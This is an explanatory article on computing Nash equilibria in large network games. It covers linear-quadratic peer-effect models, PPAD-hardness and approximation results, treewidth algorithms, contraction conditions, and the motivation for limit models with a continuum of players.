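# Computing Nash equilibria in large network games, and replacing the finite game with a limit model

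## Network games, Nash equilibrium and what makes a large game high-dimensional

A network game models strategic choice among players who each have links to some of the others and care about what those others do. Pupils, for example, decide how hard to study partly by looking at their friends, and a firm's return on research depends on its partners' research. Economists use network games to study these peer effects in education, crime and the adoption of new technology. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Finding the equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra for three players, but it may take a great deal of computing for a city, and the analyst will rarely have a complete record of who has links to whom. One line of work therefore replaces the large finite game with a game of infinitely many players,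 solves that game, and uses the solution to approximate an equilibrium of the original.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Nash (1950) set out the general framework in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. A game has N players, each with a finite set of actions, or pure strategies. Every combination of actions, one per player, gives each player a definite payment. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which picks an action at random with probabilities the player chooses. Its payoff is the expected payment. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player.

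A strategy is a best response for player i if it earns i the highest payoff obtainable against the other players' fixed strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. In Nash's terms, one profile "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best response to the other profile, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. His existence proof maps each profile to the set of all profiles that counter it. This set is convex because a mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and limits of countering profiles still counter because payoffs are continuous. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile lies in its own set and is therefore an equilibrium.

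The proof does not give a method for finding the equilibrium. Computer scientists have since classified the search as one of the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take a very long time. The proof also does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium. Nash noted that outside two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs.

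Computers and limit models usually give approximate answers, so we also need a definition of approximate equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) uses this standard definition. *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (Otsuka, 2025) requires only that at least a 1 − ε share of the players come within ε of their best payoff. With 10,000 players and ε = 0.01, up to 100 players could fall far short of their best payoff and the strategy profile would still qualify.

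### Payoffs that run through a network

In a network game, the links show whose actions affect whose payoffs. Jackson and Zenou illustrate this in their survey *Games on Networks* (2012) with two games in which each player chooses 0 or 1. In the majority game, a player prefers 1 (such as buying a product or attending a party) when more than half of their neighbours choose 1, and prefers 0 when fewer than half do. In the "best-shot" game, choosing 1 means buying something easily lent, such as a book. A player would rather borrow from a neighbour than buy, but would rather buy than go without.

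In a network of three players on a line, the middle player is linked to both end players, who are not linked to each other. The majority game then has two equilibria in pure strategies, everyone choosing 0 or everyone choosing 1, because each end player copies the middle. The best-shot game also has two. In one, only the middle player buys the book, and in the other, only the two end players do. Economists call actions strategic complements when a neighbour's action makes one's own more attractive, as in the majority game, and strategic substitutes when it makes one's own less attractive, as in the best-shot game.

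Most of the work on large networks uses actions that vary continuously, such as hours of effort. Parise and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Graphon Games*, describe the network by an adjacency matrix A, whose entry A_ij is the strength of the link between players i and j (1 or 0 if links are simply present or absent). Player i chooses an action s_i and faces the local aggregate

z_i = (1/N) Σ_j A_ij s_j,

a weighted sum of the other players' actions. The payoff depends on s_i, on z_i, and on a parameter θ_i that allows players to differ. Other people's behaviour reaches player i only through the single number z_i.

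The workhorse example is the linear-quadratic game, with payoff

−s²/2 + s(αz + θ).

The first term is a cost of effort that rises ever more steeply. In the second, θ is the return a player would get from acting alone, and α measures the strength of peer effects, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives −s + αz + θ = 0, so the best response is s = αz + θ, or 0 if that number is negative. Each player's best response is linear in the neighbours' actions, which accounts for much of the model's popularity. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, showed that the equilibrium action in such games is proportional to the player's Bonacich centrality, a measure from sociology that counts the chains of links starting from a person and gives long chains less weight.

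### Three players on a line, solved by hand

Take the same line of three players, with α = 0.9 and θ = 1 for everyone. Since N = 3, each neighbour's action enters the best response with weight 0.9/3 = 0.3. The two end players are in identical positions, so call their common action e and the middle player's action m. The best responses are

e = 1 + 0.3m and m = 1 + 0.3(e + e) = 1 + 0.6e.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives e = 1.3 + 0.18e, so e = 1.3/0.82 ≈ 1.585 and m = 1.6/0.82 ≈ 1.951. A player with no links would choose 1. All three players choose more than that because of the others, and the middle player chooses the most purely because of its position.

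Repeated best responses converge to the same point. If everyone starts at 1, the end players move to 1.3 and the middle one to 1.6; the next round brings 1.48 and 1.78, and the one after that 1.534 and 1.888. Peer effects are weak enough for the process to converge when α times the largest eigenvalue of A, divided by N, is below 1, the curvature of a player's own payoff. The eigenvalue measures how much the network can amplify a change in actions. For the line it is √2, which gives a scaled value of about 0.42. This contraction condition also guarantees that the equilibrium exists and is unique. Nash's theorem does not apply here because it covers finite sets of actions, and effort in this game has no upper limit. When α is above about 2.12, the three-player game has no equilibrium because every increase in effort leads to a larger one.

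Rounding the actions in this example to 1.5, 2 and 1.5 gives an ε-equilibrium. The best responses to that profile are 1.6, 1.9 and 1.6, so each player is off by 0.1. In the linear-quadratic game, missing the best response by δ lowers a player's payoff by δ²/2, which is 0.005 here, so the rounded profile is a 0.005-Nash equilibrium. Because payoffs are flat near the optimum, ε can be small even when the error in the actions is noticeably larger.

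A value of α taken from one paper is hard to interpret without knowing how that paper normalises neighbours' efforts. Parise and Ozdaglar include the factor 1/N because they compare networks of different sizes, and they remark that most of the literature leaves it out. Zenou (2026), in *Peer vs. Network Effects*, uses both the plain sum of neighbours' efforts and their average (the sum divided by the player's own number of neighbours). With α = 0.9 and θ = 1 on the three-player line, the average version makes everyone choose 10, and the middle player's advantage disappears. The plain sum gives no equilibrium, because 0.9 × √2 exceeds 1.

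### Three quantities that go by the name of dimension

Papers on large games often describe them as high-dimensional, and the word covers at least three different numbers.

One source of high dimensionality is the size of the payoff table. In a general game where each of N players has two actions, there are 2^N combinations of actions and N payoffs for each combination, so a complete description takes N·2^N entries. At N = 30 that is about 3.2 × 10^10. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out the same growth in models of many learning agents, where a description with one entry per joint action is exponentially long in the number of agents.

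A network with few links per player makes this number much smaller. Kearns and colleagues introduced graphical games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. If everyone has d neighbours, each player's table needs 2^(d+1) entries and the whole game needs N·2^(d+1), so thirty players with four neighbours each need 960 entries in total. (Kearns and colleagues count each player as their own neighbour, so the exponent in their formula is k rather than d + 1.) For m actions per player, *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) compares N·m^(d+1) entries with N·m^N for the full table. The saving disappears if everyone is linked to everyone else, because then d = N − 1 and the game needs the full table. Even then, the linear-quadratic game needs no table, because one formula gives the payoffs and only α, the θs and the network have to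 be specified.

A network game with N players has N equilibrium actions to find, however few neighbours each player has, and the analyst generally cannot find them one neighbourhood at a time. If one end player's θ rises from 1 to 2 in the three-player example, the other end player's equilibrium action rises from 1.585 to about 1.695. The two end players are not linked and the second player's payoff function is unchanged, but the middle player responds to the first and the second responds to the middle player. Kearns and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which local interactions can have effects across the whole game.

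The difficulty of solving for N unknowns depends on the equations. An ordinary computer can easily solve a thousand linear equations. The problem becomes harder when best responses are nonlinear, when there are several equilibria, or when a larger problem requires computing the equilibrium repeatedly.

The network also makes a large game high-dimensional. Among N players, N(N − 1)/2 pairs might be linked. That is 499,500 pairs when N = 1,000, and doubling N roughly quadruples the number. If each of 1,000 people has ten contacts, only 5,000 links exist, about 1% of the possible ones, but someone still has to find out which pairs are linked.

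| Quantity | Formula | N = 30 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, general game with two actions | N·2^N | 3.2 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^304 |
| Payoff table, ten neighbours each | N·2^11 | 61,440 | 2,048,000 |
| Unknown actions in the equilibrium | N | 30 | 1,000 |
| Possible links | N(N − 1)/2 | 435 | 499,500 |

Local payoffs, then, deal with the first row of the table and leave the last two as they were.

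### Replacing the players with a continuum

A limit game instead replaces the N players with a continuum, for instance one player for every point between 0 and 1, and replaces sums over players with integrals. Each player is then too small to affect any aggregate, and random variation in who is connected to whom can average out. The idea is older than the network literature. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's theorem to a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on the payoff functions, an equilibrium exists in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomises. Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, restated the model in terms of distributions, which record what share of the population has given payoffs and takes a given action, rather than each individual's choice. This made existence proofs much easier. For a related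 class of games, *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* shows that if each player in a finite game is replaced with m copies, the sets of equilibria converge to the limit game's equilibrium as m grows, provided that equilibrium is unique.

In the older continuum models, as Otsuka notes, players respond to a summary of what society as a whole does. In a network, each player responds to a different summary, so Parise and Ozdaglar added a function called a graphon, which serves as the adjacency matrix for a continuum of players. They give two reasons for using such a model, both concerning a planner who wants to influence behaviour on a large network. First, the planner's optimisation problem is very high-dimensional, and its dimension often grows with the network. Second, the planner seldom has the detailed network data that the finite model requires, because collecting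 them is extremely expensive or, for reasons of privacy or commercial secrecy, impossible.

Otsuka repeats both complaints but applies the first to the analysis of Nash equilibrium itself, which he says requires researchers to solve high-dimensional optimisation problems. Parise and Ozdaglar's version is more convincing for the linear-quadratic game. Finding one equilibrium of that game means solving N equations, which are linear when all actions are positive. The planner has a harder task because they must choose N adjustments to the players' incentives, each of which shifts the equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar report that this becomes computationally challenging beyond a few hundred players.

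Moving to a continuum lowers the dimension only when the limit network has a simple structure. An equilibrium of the limit game assigns an action to every point of an interval, so it formally has infinitely many unknowns. If players fall into K groups, and members of a group have the same incentives and the same chances of a link to everyone else, the limit equilibrium reduces to K numbers. The analyst then needs the group sizes and the link rates between groups instead of a full list of links.

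## How hard equilibria are to compute when the network is arbitrary

The case for a limit model depends partly on how hard the finite game is to solve. The three-player game on a line took only a little algebra because best responses were linear and peer effects were weak. When links and payoffs can take any form, no known algorithm reliably finds even a good approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that no such algorithm exists, most of which involve the complexity class PPAD.

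### A search that always has an answer

PPAD is built around a problem called End-of-the-Line, which concerns a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits. Each vertex has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is too large to write down, so the input is two small circuits, S and P, which compute the next and previous vertices for a given string. The all-zeros string has an outgoing arrow and no incoming one. The task is to find any other vertex where a line starts or stops. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2015) states this as finding a string x for which P(S(x)) ≠ x, or for which S(P(x)) ≠ x and x is not all zeros.

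With n = 3, the line might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and stop at 110, which is then a solution. A line that starts in a finite graph has to stop somewhere, so every instance has a solution. But following the line may take close to 2^n steps. For n = 100, a computer taking a billion steps a second could need about 4 × 10^13 years, and no known shortcut works for every pair of circuits. PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line can be translated into it in the same way, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for the other.

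NP-completeness is the more familiar sign of a hard problem, but it does not suit a search that always has a solution. Suppose someone could turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria each showed either an assignment satisfying the formula or that none exists. Since every finite game has an equilibrium, every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe that such proofs do not exist in general. Problems about equilibria can be NP-hard when the answer can be no, such as deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with total payoff above some level.

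Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou write in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that PPAD was defined in 1991 in large part to classify the Nash problem. They proved PPAD-completeness for three-player games and for graphical games, and Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, which a computer cannot print in full, so the three-player theorem concerns ε-Nash equilibria with exponentially small ε. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness result to errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game. An ε-Nash equilibrium may be far from any exact one. Getting close to an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is complete for another class, FIXP, which covers fixed points of algebraic functions.

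### Games whose players do arithmetic

The hardness proofs use games that carry out computations. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents a number. To make player z copy the number held by player x, the construction adds a third player, w. If w chooses 1, w gets a payoff of 1 whenever x chooses 1. If w chooses 0, w gets 1 whenever z chooses 1. Player z gets 1 for matching w's action. If z's number were below x's, w would choose 1 and z would match it, so z's number would be 1, which can't be below x's. If z's number were above x's, w would choose 0 and z would match it, so z's number would be 0, which can't be above x's. The two numbers are therefore equal in every equilibrium.

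Similar gadgets add, subtract and compare numbers. Their outputs can feed back into their inputs, forming a circuit with loops, called a generalised circuit. Solving it means finding values that satisfy every gate at once. For example, a gate might output 1 when its input is below 1/2, 0 when it is above 1/2, and any value when it is exactly 1/2. If the gate's output is also its input, the only consistent value is 1/2. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses a small loop of this kind to show how such circuits resemble the fixed-point problem in Nash's proof.

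The most relevant result for network games is Rubinstein's 2015 theorem on polymatrix games, in which each linked pair of players plays a separate two-player game, each player uses the same action in all of their games, and the payoffs add up. Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Having few links therefore does not make a game easy to solve, even though the game can be written down with at most 16 payoffs per player.

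Two-action polymatrix games are also close to the network games of the previous section. A player's gain from choosing 1 over 0 is a constant plus a weighted sum of the neighbours' actions, and only that gain matters for equilibrium. However, the weights can be negative and can differ between the two directions of a link, and the hardness proof relies on this freedom.

Rubinstein's proof first turns the lines of End-of-the-Line into a continuous function on a high-dimensional cube, whose approximate fixed points can be used to find the ends of lines. A generalised circuit computes the function, and a game simulates the circuit. Chen, Deng and Teng had used a different function, which fails at coarse accuracy. In n dimensions, there can be a point where the function's displacement is the average of n unit moves, one along each axis, so each coordinate changes by only 1/n. If the allowed error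 is 1/n, that point counts as an approximate fixed point even though it gives no information about the line. Rubinstein replaced the function with an older construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that has no such false solutions.

### How coarse an approximation is still hard to find

Rubinstein's constant was small and unspecified, so every accuracy of practical interest might still have been easy to achieve. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos ruled out much of that range in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). In their circuit problem, each node takes the value 0, 1 or "neither". The key gate, PURIFY, has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or 1 to both outputs, and if the input is "neither", at least one output must still be 0 or 1. A game that simulates these gates only has to tell a clear 0 from a clear 1, so it can tolerate large errors.

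This approach gave hardness for generalised circuits at every error below 1/10. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) then showed in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more. A hardness proof that starts from generalised circuits and needs them to be hard at an error of 1/6 or more must therefore use some further property of the game.

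Graphical games stay hard at much larger errors. Suppose that each player has two actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and chooses by tossing a fair coin. Each player expects the average of the two actions' payoffs, so switching to the better action gains half the difference, which is at most 1/2. Coin-tossing is therefore always a 1/2-Nash equilibrium. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) proves matching lower bounds. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that finding an approximate equilibrium with error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than coin-tossing in every such game.

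Well-supported ε-equilibria are even harder to compute. They require every action that a player uses with positive probability to have a payoff within ε of the best available, whereas an ordinary ε-equilibrium allows a player to choose a very bad action with small probability. In two-action graphical games, finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is hard for every constant ε below 1.

### When each player has little influence

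In the local aggregate z_i, each neighbour's action has weight 1/N, so one person has little effect on anyone else in a large game. A game is λ-Lipschitz if no player can change another player's payoff by more than λ by switching actions. A λ-Lipschitz game with N players and m actions each has an ε-Nash equilibrium in pure strategies whenever

ε ≥ λ√(8N log(2mN)).

To see why, suppose every player in a mixed equilibrium draws one action from their mixed strategy. If each player has little influence on the others' payoffs, the random draws nearly cancel out, and with positive probability all players' payoffs are simultaneously close to their expected values. With λ = 1/N and two actions, the formula guarantees a pure equilibrium with ε of about 0.09 for 10,000 players and about 0.01 for a million.

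Computing this pure equilibrium can still be PPAD-complete, even in polymatrix games, for suitable pairs of ε and λ that depend on N. A copying argument shows how a game can be hard to solve even when each player has little influence on the others. It starts from a hard game with n players, each with three neighbours, and replaces every player with k identical copies. Each copy responds to the share of a neighbour's copies choosing 1, where the original player responded to the probability that the neighbour chooses 1. If every copy's action is within ε of its best, those shares form a well-supported ε-equilibrium of the original game. Finding a pure ε-equilibrium of the copied game is therefore enough to solve the original.

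With k = n², the copied game has N = n³ players. Each has up to 3N^(2/3) neighbours, and no player can change another's payoff by more than N^(−2/3). For any constant ε, the formula guarantees a pure ε-equilibrium once N is large enough, but finding one remains hard. The fraction of possible links that exist falls towards zero as N grows, so the network is not dense in the sense that graphon models require. Keeping it dense would require holding n fixed and letting only k grow, and a computer could then search a grid of the n shares.

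### Letting a few players be dissatisfied

An analyst may accept an outcome in which some players are far from their best payoff. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein studied such outcomes in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy* (2015). In an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium, at most a share δ of the players can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Otsuka's definition of approximate equilibrium is the special case δ = ε.

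The earlier hardness proofs do not cover this relaxation, because they no longer work if even a few well-placed gates fail. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that the problem is still PPAD-hard for some positive constants ε and δ. They compared this conjecture, which became known as PCP for PPAD, with the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem for NP. Under that theorem, anyone can check a suitably written proof by reading a few randomly chosen bits. A circuit in which every false solution violates at least 1% of the gates has the same property, since testing 500 random gates exposes a false solution with probability above 99%.

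The conjecture's constants have to be small, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos gave a polynomial-time algorithm for generalised circuits that works for any constant ε > 0 when more than a fifth of the gates are allowed to fail. Their algorithm deletes a limited number of gates to break the rest into small clusters, then solves each cluster by exhaustive search. An appendix to *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the generalised-circuit and Pure-Circuit forms of the conjecture are equivalent, although δ can differ between them.

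As recently as May 2026, hardness results depended on assuming the conjecture. Deligkas and colleagues used it to show that certain market equilibria are hard to find when each buyer needs only an approximately optimal bundle. They also proved that hardness for a broad class of such markets would imply the conjecture.

An internal OpenAI model has since proved it. OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, as part of the results accompanying *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the translation turns an instance of size n into one of size n times a power of log n. Some papers from the same month still state their theorems conditionally, including *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), on the allocation of goods without money. According to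 *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the 372 problems in the release came with complete proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days, so the current version of any of these papers is worth checking before building on it.

Babichenko and colleagues had shown that, if their conjecture holds, weak equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player. The theorem removes the need to assume the conjecture. For small enough ε, the hardness also applies to Otsuka's notion of equilibrium on arbitrary finite networks. Nobody has established how small ε must be, so the theorem does not settle whether it is hard to find a profile that leaves 1% of players dissatisfied.

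### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if any problem in PPAD lacks one. It doesn't show how much longer than polynomial time the computation must take. To estimate that, researchers assume that some basic problem requires a specific running time. In October 2026, the best-known of these assumptions proved false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three variables each, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI model found a faster algorithm. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), ignoring polynomial factors, and notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound.

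The main time bounds for equilibrium computation rely on a different assumption, ETH for PPAD, which is the hypothesis that solving End-of-the-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the size of its two circuits. The tilde means the exponent may be as small as n divided by some fixed power of log n.

The new algorithm speeds up End-of-the-Line. Fortnow points out that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem to 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating End-of-the-Line adds fewer. If each gate gets its own variable, the statement "x is a solution" becomes a formula with a number of variables proportional to n. Running the algorithm repeatedly, fixing one variable at a time, then finds a solution in about the time quoted above. A version of ETH for PPAD with a lower bound of 2^(cn) would therefore be false.

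The algorithm does not refute the version with the tilde, because it divides the exponent by only about √log n/log log n, which is less than a single factor of log n. This divisor grows so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is only 2 when n = 2^256. Deng and colleagues likewise conclude that the result does not directly contradict ETH for PPAD. To refute the assumption, an algorithm would need an exponent below n/(log n)^c for every constant c, such as n^0.99. Still, the result limits how strong the assumption can be, since End-of-the-Line is provably easier than the simple 2^(cn) version required.

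Lipton, Markakis and Mehta studied two-player games in which each player has m actions. They observed that if each player draws about (log m)/ε² actions from their equilibrium strategy and mixes evenly over the draws, the result is still an ε-Nash equilibrium. A computer can therefore find one by trying all such mixtures, which takes time m^O((log m)/ε²). This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 690 before any constant factor, so the algorithm is impractical at that size.

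In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved under ETH for PPAD that, for some constant ε, no algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in substantially less than m^(log m) time. The proof turns a circuit of size n into a game in which log m is roughly √n, so a time of 2^n for the circuit corresponds to m^(log m) for the game. Dividing the exponent n by a power of log n divides the game's exponent by only a power of log log m, and Rubinstein's bound already allows for that loss. Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues showed that for any ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time.

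*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that, under PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD, the (log m)/ε² in the exponent is essentially optimal as ε shrinks. It also proves a similar bound for free games, in which a referee sends independent questions to two cooperating players, but that proof assumes plain ETH and no longer holds. The bound could probably be recovered, since the proof uses ETH only to rule out running times of 2^O(n^(1−η)) for a constant η > 0, and the new algorithm is much slower than that.

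| Task | Claimed lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equilibrium for a small constant ε; three neighbours, two actions | More than polynomial | PPAD ≠ P |
| The same, with a small share δ of players exempt | More than polynomial | PPAD ≠ P |
| ε-equilibrium for a small constant ε; two players, m actions | m^((log m)^(1−o(1))) | ETH for PPAD |
| ε-equilibrium with shrinking ε; two players, m actions | m^(((log m)/ε²)^(1−o(1))) | ETH for PPAD |
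| Value of a free game of size m, with shrinking error ε | m^(((log m)/ε²)^(1−o(1))) | ETH, now refuted |

The results in the second and fourth rows previously depended on an assumption that the PCP theorem proves. In the formulas, o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the game grows.

### Pure equilibria and tree-like networks

A network game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, if one player wants to match a neighbour's action and the neighbour wants the actions to differ, one of them always wants to switch. Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete in general.

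The shape of the network can make a pure equilibrium easy to find. On a line, each player's best response depends only on the actions of their immediate neighbors. A computer can move along the line from left to right and record, for each pair of adjacent actions, whether some choice of actions further left has every player there best-responding. With N players and m actions each, this takes about N·m³ checks. For 1,000 players with two actions, that is about 8,000 checks, compared with 2^1,000 possible action profiles.

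The same method extends to networks with small treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. A network has treewidth at most w if its players can be placed in overlapping groups of at most w + 1, arranged in a tree, so that every two linked players share a group and the groups containing any given player are connected in the tree. Trees have treewidth 1, and a network that links every pair of players has treewidth N − 1. For each group, the computer stores each member's action and a running count of that member's neighbours who have chosen 1. If links have equal weight and nobody has more than d neighbours, each group needs a table of at most (2(d + 1))^(w+1) entries. With d = 10, this bound is 234,256 entries for w = 3, which is easily manageable, but about 10^68 for w = 50.

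This method is impractical for dense networks because their treewidth is too large. A network of treewidth w always has a player with at most w links, so if every player has at least 50 links, the treewidth is at least 50.

Mixed equilibria are harder to compute, even on trees, because a probability can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm cannot list them all. Two-action games on paths and cycles have a polynomial-time algorithm. On trees with a fixed number of actions, an approximation scheme makes finding an ε-equilibrium tractable, but finding an exact equilibrium can still be intractable. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) proves that the exact problem is PPAD-complete on trees with at most 20 actions per player and on simple paths with at most 400.

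### Whether players can reach equilibrium themselves

The hardness theorems limit an argument economists often use to justify equilibrium, that players adjust their behaviour over time until nobody wants to change. If an adjustment rule reached an ε-equilibrium of every network game within a polynomial number of rounds, and a computer could simulate each round quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding ε-equilibria. PPAD-hardness makes such an algorithm very unlikely for small ε. The PCP theorem extends this objection to rules that leave a small enough share of players dissatisfied.

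Another limit concerns how much information players must exchange, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. Suppose each player knows only their own payoff function and learns about the others by watching what they do. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem by Babichenko and Rubinstein that for some constant ε > 0, players in general two-action games must exchange exponentially many bits to reach even an (ε, ε)-weak equilibrium. Since N players with two actions each reveal at most N bits per round, any such learning process must take exponentially many rounds on some games.

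Describing the general games in that theorem takes a payoff table with 2^N entries per player. In a two-action network game where each player has three neighbours, a player's whole table has only 16 numbers and fits in a short message. Rubinstein's 2015 paper cites a related result by Goldberg and Roth that, for any family of games with a short description, a polynomial number of questions about payoffs is enough to determine an ε-equilibrium. On a sparse network, the difficulty lies in computing an equilibrium rather than in gathering the payoff information.

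Play does converge in some classes of game. *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, by Cai and Daskalakis, shows that in polymatrix games where all the players' payoffs always sum to zero, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time and no-regret learning converges to one. A no-regret rule ensures that, in the long run, a player does about as well on average as with the best single action in hindsight. If two players repeatedly best-respond in the matching game above, their actions cycle forever, but under no-regret learning their average behaviour settles at the equilibrium in which both randomise evenly.

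### Reading a worst-case theorem for one particular game

A PPAD-hardness theorem implies that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some games, unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, but it does not establish whether a given game is one of them. The hard instances encode circuits, which requires players who want to match some neighbours and differ from others, and many economic models have no such mixture.

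If all peer effects are positive and players choose 0 or 1, the analyst can start with everyone at 0 and let players who would gain switch to 1, one at a time. Each switch makes 1 more attractive to the others, so nobody wants to switch back, and the process stops at a pure equilibrium after at most N switches. A pure equilibrium is just as easy to find in the best-shot game from the previous section, which has negative peer effects. The analyst can go through the players in any order and let each buy the book unless a neighbour already has it. At the end, everyone who did not buy has a neighbour who did, and no two buyers are neighbours. The linear-quadratic game is also easy to solve whenever the contraction condition holds, however irregular the network.

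The theorems also concern how computing time grows with N, so they set no limit for a game of a fixed size, such as 1,000 players. Checking a proposed strategy profile is much easier than finding an equilibrium. If a network game has a simple formula for best responses, a computer can calculate how much each player would gain by switching and take the largest gain as ε. This works for a profile from any source, including a heuristic with no guarantee, as long as the finite network and its payoffs are known.

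## Solving the finite game directly, and where that stops working

An analyst who has the complete network of a linear-quadratic game can often compute its equilibrium with ordinary linear algebra, despite the PPAD-hardness of arbitrary games. The first step is to check the contraction condition,

c = |α| λ_max(A)/N < 1,

where λ_max(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. If it holds, the analyst can repeat best responses until the actions settle, as in the three-player example, or solve the linear system

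(I − (α/N)A) s = θ,

where I is the identity matrix and s and θ list the players' actions and standalone returns. This is the best-response formula s = αz + θ written for everyone at once.

The linear system gives the equilibrium only if its solution has no negative actions. This always holds when α and θ are positive, but not when α is negative. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) uses a star network as one of its examples. For a star with a centre linked to three outer players, α = −2 and θ = 1, each neighbour's action lowers a player's best response by half the size of that action, and the contraction factor c is about 0.87. The linear system gives −2 for the centre and 2 for the outer players, so it does not give the equilibrium. Best responses replace negative numbers with 0, and if everyone starts at 1, they reach the true equilibrium in four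 rounds, with the centre choosing 0 and the outer players choosing 1.

### Why the largest eigenvalue matters

A player's best responses to two profiles s and s′ differ by at most |α|/N times the size of that player's entry in A(s − s′), because replacing negative numbers with 0 never moves two numbers further apart. In a symmetric network, multiplying a vector by A increases its length by a factor of at most λ_max(A). A round of best responses therefore multiplies the distance between the two profiles by at most c = |α|λ_max(A)/N. When c is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that repeated rounds converge to it from any starting profile. Parise and Ozdaglar use the same argument for other payoffs, replacing |α| with the largest effect of the local aggregate on a player's marginal payoff, divided by the curvature of the player's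 own payoff.

The analyst can also use this argument to decide when to stop. If the last round moved the actions by a distance d, the remaining error is at most cd/(1 − c), which equals d when c = 0.5.

A computer can estimate λ_max(A) by repeatedly multiplying a positive vector by A and measuring how fast it grows. Often an upper bound is enough. The eigenvalue never exceeds the largest number of links any player has, so |α| < 1 guarantees contraction on every network under the 1/N normalisation. For connected networks with links of equal weight, Ballester and colleagues replace the eigenvalue in their condition with √(2L + N − 1), where L is the number of links. In a star with a million players, the eigenvalue is about 1,000, their bound is about 1,732, and the largest number of links is 999,999. If a million players have 20 links each, the eigenvalue and the largest number of links are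 both 20, and their bound is about 4,583.

### Equilibrium as a count of chains

When α is positive and θ is the same for everyone, the solution of the linear system expands into a series,

s = θ(1 + (α/N)A1 + (α/N)²A²1 + …),

where the bare 1 is a list of ones. Player i's entry in A^k1 is the number of chains of k links that start at i, including chains that double back. The series is the player's Bonacich centrality, with each chain of k links discounted by (α/N)^k.

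On the three-player line with α/N = 0.3, the middle player has two chains of one link, two of two links and four of three. With θ = 1, the series 1 + 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.108 + … adds up to 1.951. The running totals match the middle player's actions in the earlier rounds of best responses, since each round carries influence one link further. If players have different standalone returns, each chain counts in proportion to the θ of the player at its far end.

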